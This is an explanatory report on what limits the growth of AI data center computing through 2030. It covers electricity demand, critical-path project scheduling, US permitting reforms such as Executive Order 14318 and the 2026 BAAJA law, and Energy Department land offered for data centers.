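# Government Action on Permits and Energy and the Limits on AI Computing Through 2030

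## How a government decision can change what limits AI computing

AI computing is the work that specialized chips do to train AI models and run them for users. Most of it happens in data centers, which are buildings or campuses that hold many thousands of these chips. The largest draw as much electricity as a city. Power grids, equipment factories and local authorities can't keep up with the pace at which companies want to open these sites. Since January 2025, the US federal government has responded by speeding up permits, opening public land, rewriting grid rules and supporting power plants. China's government directs the expansion of the country's power system.

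These measures can add computing by the end of 2030 only if they act on the input in shortest supply, which planners call the binding constraint. While that input is scarce, more of anything else adds no computing. A county that issues a building permit in a week does not get its data center any sooner if the utility needs five years to connect it to the grid.

### What an AI data center needs

Computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of an AI data center's capital cost, according to Bank of America research cited in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). This equipment includes AI chips, the fast memory packaged beside each chip, the servers that hold them, and the high-speed networks that connect the servers. The rest of the money pays for things that often take longer to get: land, permits, a building,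 cooling, an electricity supply, transformers that lower the voltage for the servers, and the electricians and engineers to install it all. The equipment also draws unusually large amounts of power for its size. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects that within a few years, AI data centers will concentrate the peak electricity demand of 65 households in a space the size of a refrigerator.

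Delays in opening a data center are expensive because the chips are expensive. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, opening a 100-megawatt (MW) US site a year late reduces its lifetime value by about $543 million, while a doubling of electricity prices reduces it by $441 million. Developers therefore care a lot about time to power, the time from choosing a site to having electricity for its computers.

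The industry measures data centers in megawatts, and converting megawatts to chips takes one multiplication:

power of the whole site = number of chips × rated power of each chip × overhead

The overhead covers servers, networking, cooling and losses in power distribution. To account for it, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, multiplies the chips' power by 2.5. This is consistent with its separate finding, in *AI energy use*, that the chips take about 40 percent of a site's power.

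The power needed per chip varies between data centers. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the US power industry's research institute with forecasts by Epoch AI, describes xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, which ran 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips on a peak capacity of about 150 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip. The plan for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was 1.2 gigawatts (GW) for 400,000 newer Blackwell chips, or 3,000 watts each. At these rates, one gigawatt (1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) can run about 670,000 H100s or 330,000 Blackwells. The Blackwells do more computing in total because each is much faster.

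Published power figures also differ in what they include. "IT power" covers only the computing hardware, while "facility power" adds cooling and other building loads. A grid connection has to supply the full facility power.

### How much power AI uses, and how much it may use in 2030

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. The estimate assumes that all the chips run at full power at once, so actual consumption is lower.

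No equally direct count exists for the United States. EPRI assumed that half of the world's AI capacity was in the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of advanced AI computing clusters at almost three-quarters in May 2025. Applying those shares to 30 GW gives an estimate of 15 to 22 GW for the United States.

Individual AI data centers have grown faster than almost any other kind of industrial load. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 MW on average. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for overhead at this type of site, New Carlisle's total facility power is about 1.2 GW.

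Epoch AI reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing has doubled every seven, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026. Better chips explain the difference, since the two rates imply about 40 percent more computing per watt each year, which matches the measured improvement in hardware. The power trend may not hold, though. Another 18 months of growth at that rate would bring the record to about 3.6 GW in the spring of 2028, but the largest site Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, has a planned IT power of 2.3 GW. Bigger projects may yet appear, since Epoch AI's list includes only sites where construction has started.

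The usual reference point for 2030 is a projection that EPRI published with Epoch AI in August 2025. It started from 10 GW worldwide and 5 GW in the United States, applied growth of 60 to 70 percent a year, and arrived at more than 100 GW worldwide and more than 50 GW in the United States. Newer data make those figures look low. The worldwide baseline has risen from 10 GW to 30 GW, partly because the earlier estimate relied on chip counts from 2024, while the later one covers more manufacturers and sales through December 2025. But with 30 GW already sold, the world would reach 100 GW in 2030 with growth of only 27 percent a year. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview from July, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that US AI data centers alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, twice the earlier US figure. Extrapolation is risky, though, because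 growth of 60 percent a year from the higher base would give more than 300 GW, nearly a quarter of current US generating capacity.

Forecasts for all data centers, not only those used for AI, give a useful cross-check. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, and will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent, with a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. Spread over a year, 649 terawatt-hours is an average draw of 74 GW. Data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they reserve, because they keep spare supply for failures and maintenance, so the same forecast implies about 148 GW of grid connections. Comparing forecasts therefore requires checking whether each one reports energy use,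 average draw or grid connections, since the last two differ by about a factor of two.

Announced projects are a poor guide to how much power data centers will use. The Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that half of the proposals above 100 MW will go ahead and half of those will reach their planned power, so about a quarter of the planned power will be used. But forecasts can also be too low. US grid supply to data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, reached about 64.4 GW in 2025, according to S&P Global, whose analysts had forecast 58 GW in June of that year.

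### One project as a critical path

A data center opens when its last missing piece arrives. Project planners describe this with strands of work. Steps within a strand follow one another, so their durations add up. The strands run side by side, so the slowest one alone sets the opening date:

T = max over strands i of (dᵢ₁ + dᵢ₂ + … + dᵢₙ)

Here T is the time from the start of the project to its opening, and dᵢ₁, dᵢ₂ and so on are the durations of the steps in strand i. The strand with the largest sum is the critical path.

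The table works through an example using illustrative numbers that don't describe any actual site. Each column keeps the changes made in the columns to its left.

| Strand and its steps, in months | Starting case | Permits cut from 12 to 3 | Grid connection cut to 24 | Generation cut to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building: permits 12, construction 18, fitting out 5 | 35 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Grid connection: study and agreement 24, lines and substation 36 | 60 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
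| Generation: contracts 6, turbine delivery 30, installation 6 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 24 |
| Chips: order to delivery 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Opening of the data center | 60 | 60 | 42 | 26 |

In the starting case, the grid connection takes 60 months, and everything else is ready long before then. Cutting permit time from 12 months to 3 lets the developer finish the building nine months sooner, but the data center still opens in month 60, so the building sits unused for nine months longer.

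Cutting the connection time from 60 months to 24 lets the site open only 18 months earlier, because the new power plant takes 42 months and becomes the limit. That gain is still large. In the model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, an 18-month delay costs a 100 MW site $877 million.

The permit reform had no effect in the second column, but it shortens the schedule once the time needed for generation also falls to 24 months. The site then opens in month 26, rather than month 35 under the old 12-month permits. The value of a reform therefore depends on what else has changed. A well-designed permit law can have no effect for years and then a large one after an unrelated grid reform.

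Developers can also change the path themselves by building a power plant on the site, which can replace both the grid connection and the distant generator. When there are two ways to get power, only the faster one affects the timeline. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that US developers typically take one to two years to procure on-site power. This is a large part of why they estimate that a major US data center takes about 24 months from project approval to first operation, even though many grid connections take longer. Individual projects vary widely. The first 147 MW at Abilene had power in 13 months, and xAI brought a 140 MW site online in 122 days, as Ostrovsky recounts. In Mumbai, the American company Colt began operating a 100 MW site six years after buying the land.

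The formula leaves out two complications. First, a delay in one strand can push back the start of another. For example, a utility may refuse to study a connection until the developer controls the land, and a lender may wait for the connection agreement before paying for the building. Second, large campuses open in phases, so the calculation applies to each block of megawatts separately. A site may run its first buildings for years before the grid can supply the last.

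### The same rule for a whole country

Across a country, the many projects reduce to a comparison between two totals:

capacity switched on in a year ≤ the smaller of (chips delivered, powered sites ready for them)

Both totals are in gigawatts and include anything left unused from earlier years. A powered site is a finished building with its electricity supply in place.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chips for 20 GW arrive in a year when powered sites can take 14 GW. Chips using 14 GW start running in the country, and the rest wait or go abroad. If the government helps prepare another 4 GW of sites, computing grows by 4 GW. If it helps prepare another 10 GW, computing grows by only 6 GW, because there are no more chips to install.

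Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks chips that are ready for installation, and according to its documentation, bringing them online takes additional time. So far, a shortage of sites has seldom left large numbers of chips idle in warehouses, because developers usually take delivery near the end of construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the risk of idle chips to grow as operators sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates.

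Power and chip supplies also differ in who can act on them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2024 that shortages of memory and advanced chip packaging constrain data centers everywhere, whereas the power shortage was a particular problem in the United States. A government that fixes its own grid can attract a larger share of the world's chips without increasing the number produced. China's position is nearly the reverse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site. Because chips are the tighter limit in China, another power plant would do little for its AI computing.

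For the United States, forecasters have estimated the two totals mostly separately. Smith and colleagues start from expected shipments of chips and servers and do not model a change in the availability of grid power. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) starts from building projects. Its low case assumes that most sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be operating by 2030. Its high case includes all of both groups and 30 percent of projects in early planning. This gives a range of 380 to 790 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 521 to 843 in the chip-based estimate. The ranges overlap too much to show which total will be smaller in 2030, and analysts disagree about whether power is the binding constraint even now.

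### Delays made by rules, queues, factories and construction

Two steps that each take 24 months can differ greatly in how much a government can shorten them. Some delays exist because a law or regulation requires them, such as an environmental review, a zoning hearing or a notice period. The authority that made the rule can shorten the delay, sometimes immediately, though opponents may challenge the change and courts may review it afterwards.

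Queues form when applications arrive faster than a utility or grid operator can study them. An applicant's wait depends on how many others are ahead, including speculative ones who may never build. New rules can shorten the queue by requiring deposits or requiring that projects be studied in batches. The operator can also hire more engineers, but even with these changes the backlog takes time to clear.

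A factory delay is the time between ordering a turbine, a transformer or a memory chip and receiving it. Permit offices can't shorten this delay. Governments can lower tariffs, place orders or subsidize a new plant, but the plant must be built before it can ship anything. Construction time depends on crews, weather and the order in which the work has to be done. Epoch AI, which estimates data center timelines from satellite images, assumes that it takes 150 days after the roof is complete to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network before operation begins.

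A single line in a project schedule often combines several of these. In the table, the 60-month grid connection consists of 24 months of study and agreement and 36 months of work on lines and a substation. A reform that eliminated the study and agreement stage would still leave 36 months of transformer orders and construction. Shortening the connection to 24 months would require a different change, such as letting the data center use existing lines if it agrees to cut its demand when the grid is strained.

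Power plants also face delays from both approvals and construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2024, new US generation projects above 20 MW waited a median of 30 months for approval of their connection requests, and took another 35 months to reach commercial operation. Faster approval can shorten the first period, but much of the second is spent on procurement and construction.

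### What the 2030 deadline rules out

To be finished by the end of 2030, a step that takes five years had to start by the end of 2025. The developer of a power plant that needs 30 months for approval and 35 months for everything after it had to apply by about the end of July 2025. A data center that takes 24 months from approval to operation can be approved as late as the end of 2028.

In December 2026, just over four years remain until the end of 2030. By the table's figures, a grid connection takes 60 months, so a developer who applies now will have it at the end of 2031. If a reform cuts that to 24 months, the developer can wait until the end of 2028 to apply, but work on the power plant, which takes 42 months, still has to start by the end of June 2027.

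Reforms take time to enact, which leaves less time to build before 2030. If an agency needs a year to write a rule that shortens permitting by nine months, a developer who waits for the rule ends up three months behind. Chip and turbine makers face longer delays, because they have to build a new factory and ramp up production before its output can go into data centers, which also take time to finish.

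For projects already under way, only the remaining steps matter. An approved plant with its turbines on order may need only a substation, and a measure that brings the substation forward by a year can add power well before 2030. For a plant that files its first application in 2027, the same measure may move the opening from 2033 to 2032.

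## Faster environmental reviews and federal permits

President Donald Trump has changed federal permitting for AI infrastructure in two main steps. In July 2025, he signed an executive order on permits for large data centers. On December 3, 2026, he signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a much broader law on environmental reviews, lawsuits and power lines. Both can shorten the wait for a federal decision. Most data center buildings don't need one, so the time savings are mainly for the pipelines, power lines and power plants that serve them.

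### What triggers a NEPA review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before making it. The decision may be to build a project, fund it, lease federal land for it, or issue a permit it needs. The duty falls on the agency, so NEPA affects private developers only by making them wait for the agency's decision. The law governs procedure, so an agency that has properly studied a project's harms may still approve it.

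Agencies review projects at three levels. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that normally have no significant environmental effect, so the agency does little more than check that a project belongs to the class. If the agency isn't sure whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, which ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a fuller study called an environmental impact statement. For that statement, the agency compares alternatives and publishes a draft for public comment.

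| Level | Time taken, on official figures | Legal limit since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | From about 2 days at one office to an average of 177 days at the Forest Service | None |
| Environmental assessment | Average of 13 months at the Department of Energy and about 19 months at the Forest Service | 1 year |
| Environmental impact statement | Average of 4.5 years, median of 3.5 years | 2 years |

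The figures for the first two levels come from a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. They are old, and they are incomplete because most agencies didn't track these reviews. The same report includes an estimate that 95 percent of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1 percent were impact statements. The figures for impact statements come from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, and cover statements finished between 2010 and 2018.

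Impact statements have become faster since then. A later CEQ count put the median for statements finished in 2024 at a little over two years. But the older average is still used in political debate. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that the White House gives 4.5 years as the average permitting review for an energy project. Measuring the new law against that number will probably overstate the time it saves.

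### Why many data centers need no federal review

Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, that the vast majority of data centers stand on private land, so developers need approval from state and local authorities rather than federal agencies. County zoning decisions and building permits don't trigger a NEPA review because they aren't federal actions. The air permit for a site's turbines doesn't trigger one either, because Congress exempted actions under the Clean Air Act.

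The pipelines and power lines that serve a data center are more likely to need a federal decision than the data center itself. A gas pipeline that crosses state lines needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must carry out a NEPA review first. A pipeline within one state usually doesn't need one. A power line across a national forest needs a federal right-of-way. A pipeline company or utility usually applies for these permits, so a data center may have all its own permits and still face a delay in its power supply.

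Wetlands are the most common federal issue on the building site itself. A developer who wants to fill a protected stream or wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. For larger impacts, the Corps issues an individual permit, with public notice and its own NEPA review. For small impacts, the Corps has nationwide permits, which approve a whole class of work in advance. The Corps does one NEPA review for the class, so a project that fits the conditions doesn't need its own.

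In 2023, in *Sackett v. EPA*, the Supreme Court greatly reduced the number of streams and wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects. Willson (2026), in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, describes the effect on data centers. For the article, POLITICO examined 95 permit records and other Army Corps documents dated between January 2024 and June 2026. At least 26 data centers were being built in sensitive streams and wetlands with streamlined permits. Dozens more, in states such as Texas, Utah and West Virginia, had no wetlands permit. In August 2025, the Corps issued the only federal permit that an Amazon-backed project near Canton, Ohio, needed, without giving the public a chance to comment. Krista Meredith, who lives nearby, learned of the project the following winter, when construction equipment was already on the site.

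Because of a court ruling, the federal permit that developers once saw as the most burdensome is now quick to get or unnecessary at many sites. The ruling came two years before the Trump administration's data center policy.

### Executive Order 14318

Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on July 23, 2025. It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI, enough to run roughly 33,000 Blackwell chips. The order also covers what these facilities depend on, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, substations, turbines, transformers and chips, and the factories that make them.

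A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests:

- The sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- The project adds more than 100 MW of electric load.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Any facility that fits the order's definition of a data center project passes the 100 MW test. The $500 million test therefore matters mostly for suppliers that use little electricity, such as a transformer factory or a pipeline.

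The order first requires the Secretary of Commerce to launch an initiative to provide financial support for qualifying projects. This support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Federal money can trigger a NEPA review, so under the order, agencies presume that federal assistance covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government enough control for the project to count as a major federal action. The order provides no funds of its own, and all of its provisions depend on money that Congress has appropriated.

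The order gave agencies 10 days to send CEQ a list of existing categorical exclusions that could make qualifying projects easier to build. NEPA lets one agency adopt another's exclusions, so other agencies could use one agency's exclusion for substations without a new rulemaking. CEQ must also work with agencies on new exclusions. These must still cover only actions of a kind that normally has no significant environmental effect, which makes an exclusion easier to defend for a substation upgrade than for a new gas pipeline.

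For projects that still need several federal permits, the order uses FAST-41, a program named after a 2015 transportation law. A federal permitting council puts the agencies' reviews on one schedule and publishes it on an online dashboard, so the public can see missed dates. The program doesn't waive any permits. The council's director may first list a qualifying project as a "transparency project", which makes its schedule public, and must then expedite its move to full "covered project" status if it is eligible.

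The order also requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to help speed up permits by changing its rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws. The Army had 180 days, until January 19, 2026, to review whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency must consult federal wildlife officials before approving work that may affect a protected species. The order replaces some of these project-by-project consultations with one that covers common construction work for ten years. That consultation starts only after the Interior and Energy departments have identified sites under the order's separate program for federal land.

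### What agencies have done since

The Army Corps reissued its nationwide permits in January 2026 and named data centers among the commercial developments covered by Nationwide Permit 39. The permit still generally limits the loss of wetlands and streams to half an acre, so a campus that would fill more needs an individual permit or a different layout.

In the summer of 2026, the EPA issued guidance that exempts off-grid power plants, including gas plants that serve data centers directly, from some acid rain rules. On December 2, 2026, it released a rule that sharply limits states' power to review pipelines, mines and other energy projects under the Clean Water Act (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, Politico). The rule could help a pipeline that a state would otherwise have blocked over water quality, but it is too recent to have sped up any construction.

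These actions don't show that any data center opened sooner because of the order. The clearest case of developers avoiding a permitting step is at a site in Milam County, Texas, linked to Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. According to Willson, the developers withdrew their request for a wetlands permit after the EPA told its regulators to read the Supreme Court's ruling more narrowly. But the EPA gave that instruction in March 2025, four months before the order, and Willson doesn't establish that the site will open earlier.

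Some of the fastest construction also came before the order. xAI's 122-day project in Memphis was running in 2024. Its developers moved quickly because they reused an existing building and brought in their own power.

### How Seven County narrowed court review

Agencies write long NEPA studies partly because they expect to defend them in court. On May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court made those studies much harder to overturn.

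The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had approved it after an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A federal appeals court canceled the approval because the Board hadn't fully studied the extra oil drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, though three justices gave narrower reasons.

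The majority held that an agency may limit its study to the project under review and need not analyze the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if those effects are foreseeable. Judges must also defer to the agency's reasonable choices about how much detail to include. A flaw in the study doesn't automatically cancel the approval. A court should ask whether the agency might have rejected the project if it had done the study properly.

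By the same reasoning, FERC could approve a gas pipeline to a data center without studying the effects of the data center itself, which it doesn't regulate. The study would be shorter and give opponents less to challenge. But the ruling didn't change the time limit for lawsuits, which was up to six years for many federal permits, and a developer couldn't be sure a suit would fail until a court had heard it.

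### From the SPEED Act to the 2026 law

On December 18, 2025, the House of Representatives voted 221 to 196 to pass the SPEED Act, which would put the Court's approach into law. According to the Congressional Research Service's report on the House-passed bill, agencies would not have to consider effects that are speculative, remote from the project, or separate from it in time or place. The bill would also limit agencies' freedom to withdraw approvals they had already given, which NEPA's text does not address. Challengers would have 150 days to sue.

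The Senate wrote a broader bill instead. Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced BAAJA (S. 5653) on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, after putting its text in a House-passed tax bill, H.R. 2347, Joule Post reports. Fifteen Democrats voted for it and two Republicans voted against it, according to *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

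The House accepted the Senate's text on December 1 by 249 votes to 176 (MPR News, *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026), and the bill became law two days later (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

The act limits environmental reviews to one or two years, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). Congress put the same limits into NEPA in 2023, one year for assessments and two for impact statements, but agencies could extend them after consulting the applicant. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a summary by a conservative clean energy group that supported the bill, describes the new timelines as enforceable. Because the lengths of the limits have not changed, any gain depends on agencies meeting them. Agencies have until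 June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures. The act also creates categorical exclusions for replacing the wires on existing power lines with better ones and for upgrading existing gas pipelines, according to R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026).

**Lawsuits.** The sharpest changes concern what happens after an agency approves a project. Joule Post compares the old and new rules:

| | Before | Under the act |
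|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Up to 6 years | 150 days |
| If the court finds a flaw | It could cancel the approval or halt construction | It can only send the review back for correction, and the project may proceed |
| Who can sue | Anyone claiming injury from the decision | Only those who raised the issue during the comment period and allege direct harm |

A possible NEPA violation is also no longer enough on its own for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops work during a case. The 150-day limit applies to any suit filed since December 3, 2026, but the rule about earlier comments applies only where the comment period falls after that date. Interstate gas pipelines gain less than other projects from the 150-day limit because the Natural Gas Act already gave challengers only 60 days to go to court after FERC's final ruling on an approval.

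The act makes it harder for an agency to revoke a permit after issuing it. Renewable energy groups and Democrats wanted this protection because of the Trump administration's actions against renewable projects, according to Geman (2026), in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*. It lowers the risk that a developer will order equipment and then lose the right to use it, which may let lenders commit earlier, though it doesn't speed up the permit itself.

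**Water and wildlife.** Nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act will last ten years instead of five. States now need clear and convincing evidence to refuse to certify a project's effects on water quality, and they must decide within nine months for certain gas and transmission projects. The act also shortens consultations over endangered species and ties them to the NEPA deadlines.

The act gives FERC authority over the siting of certain interstate transmission lines, adding to its limited power to step in when states don't approve them. It also includes planning for lines between regions, changes to the queue for new power plants and wider use of technologies that let existing lines carry more power, according to Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). Much of this depends on FERC's staff. In *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, McCarthy (2026) writes that the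 main question for the commission is how to prioritize its new workload.

**Who pays for data centers' power.** The act requires large computing customers to pay the transmission costs that utilities incur for them, so that households and small businesses don't pay those costs through their bills. This doesn't itself speed up the delivery of a substation, but it could affect schedules if it reduces local opposition, or if a developer paying for an upgrade can persuade a utility to begin sooner. The act also promises local authorities technical help in assessing proposed projects, though Liu and colleagues note that the details remain unclear.

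### The dispute over the law

Many environmental groups opposed the bill and focused their campaign on data centers. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill's Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), a coalition of community, labor and environmental organizations warned of more gas-powered data centers, dirtier air and pressure on water supplies. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, said the bill would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout". Several supporters replied that the bill would do the opposite because it makes data centers cover their own costs.

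The permitting bill contains little that would speed up a building project on private land, but a data center waiting for a pipeline or a long power line could benefit a great deal. This fits with Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), which rejects both some supporters' claim that the bill wouldn't help data centers in any way and the idea that it is an unqualified gift to the industry.

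The disagreement over lawsuits is harder to settle. Joule Post cites a Breakthrough Institute review of 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, yet litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Supporters of the law can point out that most of these suits failed but still caused years of delay. Opponents can answer that agencies lost more than a quarter of the cases, so many reviews were unlawful. Under the new rules, construction may continue while an agency corrects such a review, so a developer may have already cleared a forest or filled a wetland by the time the correction reveals a problem.

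The requirement to comment first adds to this concern. A large environmental group will follow the official notices and file comments on time, but a neighbor who first hears about a pipeline when construction equipment arrives will have lost the right to sue over its NEPA review. Multiple tribal groups also opposed the bill, despite changes meant to ease their concerns about consultation on historic sites.

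Critics in Congress also objected to the timing. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon argued that Democrats should wait until January 2027, when they would control both chambers and could write a bill that favored wind and solar power. Republicans blocked votes on a set of his amendments. Supporters answered that Trump wouldn't sign a bill rewritten that way.

Whitehouse, one of the sponsors, defended the bill in *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act*, writing that it should cut Americans' electricity costs by more than $10 billion a year and create over 100,000 jobs, most of them union jobs. He wants more renewable power, which often depends on new transmission lines from windy or sunny areas. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that even groups that fought the bill consider its transmission reforms vital. But the bill's effect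 on emissions will depend heavily on which projects developers propose and agencies approve, and Trump has shown little interest in using a faster permit system for renewables.

### What the measures take off the schedule

The largest potential savings are in grid connection and generation. The table gives an upper estimate of the savings for four kinds of project.

| Project | Strand | Change in the delay | Most it could save |
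|---|---|---|---|
| Data center on private land with no federal permit | Building | None | 0 |
| Site that moves from an individual wetlands permit to a nationwide one | Building | 788 days to 313 | About 16 months |
| Power line or pipeline that needs an impact statement | Grid connection or generation | 4.5 years to 2 | 30 months |
| Solar or wind project that opponents take to court | Generation | 53 months to 38 | 15 months |

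The wetlands figures come from a 2002 study by the economists David Sunding and David Zilberman, so they are only a rough guide to current waits. Much of the saving comes from the *Sackett* ruling and the Corps rather than from the order or the act. The saving brings the opening forward only where the building strand is the critical path.

The 30-month saving is the difference between the old average time for an impact statement and the legal limit. The median in 2024 was a little over two years, so the typical saving by that measure is only a few months. The act helps most with the slowest reviews, if agencies meet their deadlines.

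A Resources for the Future study cited by Joule Post found that, among projects that completed a full impact statement, opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. Projects that went to court took 53 months to reach operation, while the rest took 38. If the act removed that whole gap, it would save an average of about 5 months per solar project and 7.5 months per wind project. The real effect is probably smaller, since opponents can still sue, and they may pick projects that would have been slow anyway. A power plant that needs no impact statement would gain even less.

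These savings also have to come early enough to matter by 2030. Suppose a utility applies in January 2027 for a line that needs an impact statement and then 36 months of construction, the time allowed for lines and a substation in the earlier example. The line would be ready at the end of 2031 if the review took two years. If a one-year environmental assessment replaced the impact statement, the line would be ready at the end of 2030, and a late transformer would delay it into 2031.

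A line that already has its approval can be finished sooner. If its 36 months of construction start in January 2027, it will be finished at the end of 2029. Under the old rules, a lawsuit could have stopped the work for 15 months and delayed completion until the spring of 2031.

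## Federal land, local zoning and bans on data centers

A county or city usually decides whether a data center can be built on private land, even when the developer has every federal permit the project needs, and many have begun to refuse. The federal government makes that decision on its own land, which it has been preparing to offer to AI companies since January 2025.

### Who decides what may stand on a site

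States have the power to regulate land use and delegate most of it to counties and cities. A local government divides its territory into zones and lists what owners may build in each. If the list for a zone includes data centers, officials mainly check that the plans meet the code. If it doesn't, the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit, which usually requires a public hearing and a vote that the developer can lose.

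States grant local zoning power, so it differs from place to place. Texas counties, for example, have almost none. Some in North Texas have tried to slow data centers anyway, but developers' legal challenges are making that difficult, according to Arauz Peña's *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (2026).

County zoning generally doesn't bind a project on federal land, because the Constitution gives Congress control of that land and federal law prevails over conflicting local rules. But in *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest. The justices assumed that federal law displaced the state's land-use planning but treated environmental regulation separately. A private data center on federal land can therefore avoid a zoning vote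 and still need state permits for air and water pollution.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order required the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites for very large AI data centers. Tenants would pay for construction and bring enough new clean power to match their demand. They were to start building by January 1, 2026, and run the data centers at full capacity by the end of 2027.

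Trump revoked that order in July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, which also aimed to speed up permits, but the search for land continued. The Energy Department had already identified 16 possible sites in April, according to its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026). Trump's order dropped the clean power condition and included gas and coal equipment in the infrastructure it promotes. It directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer "appropriate authorizations" for sites they identify, but sets no date for a lease or for construction.

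In April 2025, the Energy Department initially aimed for construction to begin by the end of that year and for operation by the end of 2027. In July, it narrowed the list to four sites, and Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants* reported that the department might choose developers by the end of the year. It later added a fifth site, at Portsmouth in Ohio.

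### What the Energy Department sites have produced

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Power source | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as main tenant | 10 GW | Existing grid for the first 800 MW, then more than 9 GW of gas | Groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026; no final agreement with the county by November 18 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra building the power plants | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Partnership announced in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
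| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW on site, first gas and later nuclear | Lease negotiations announced in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | Department turned down all proposals for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None named at selection | None given | None given | Selected in July 2025 |

The three projects with developers total 12.8 GW, but only the first 800 MW at Portsmouth has a published opening date before 2031.

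Even those 800 MW may not be built on federal land. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank, announced that it would build its campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. But in its applications to fill streams and wetlands, the company identifies a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). It has options to buy that land and planned to start construction in October. OpenAI intends to lease about 8 GW of the campus's capacity, with construction running through 2032.

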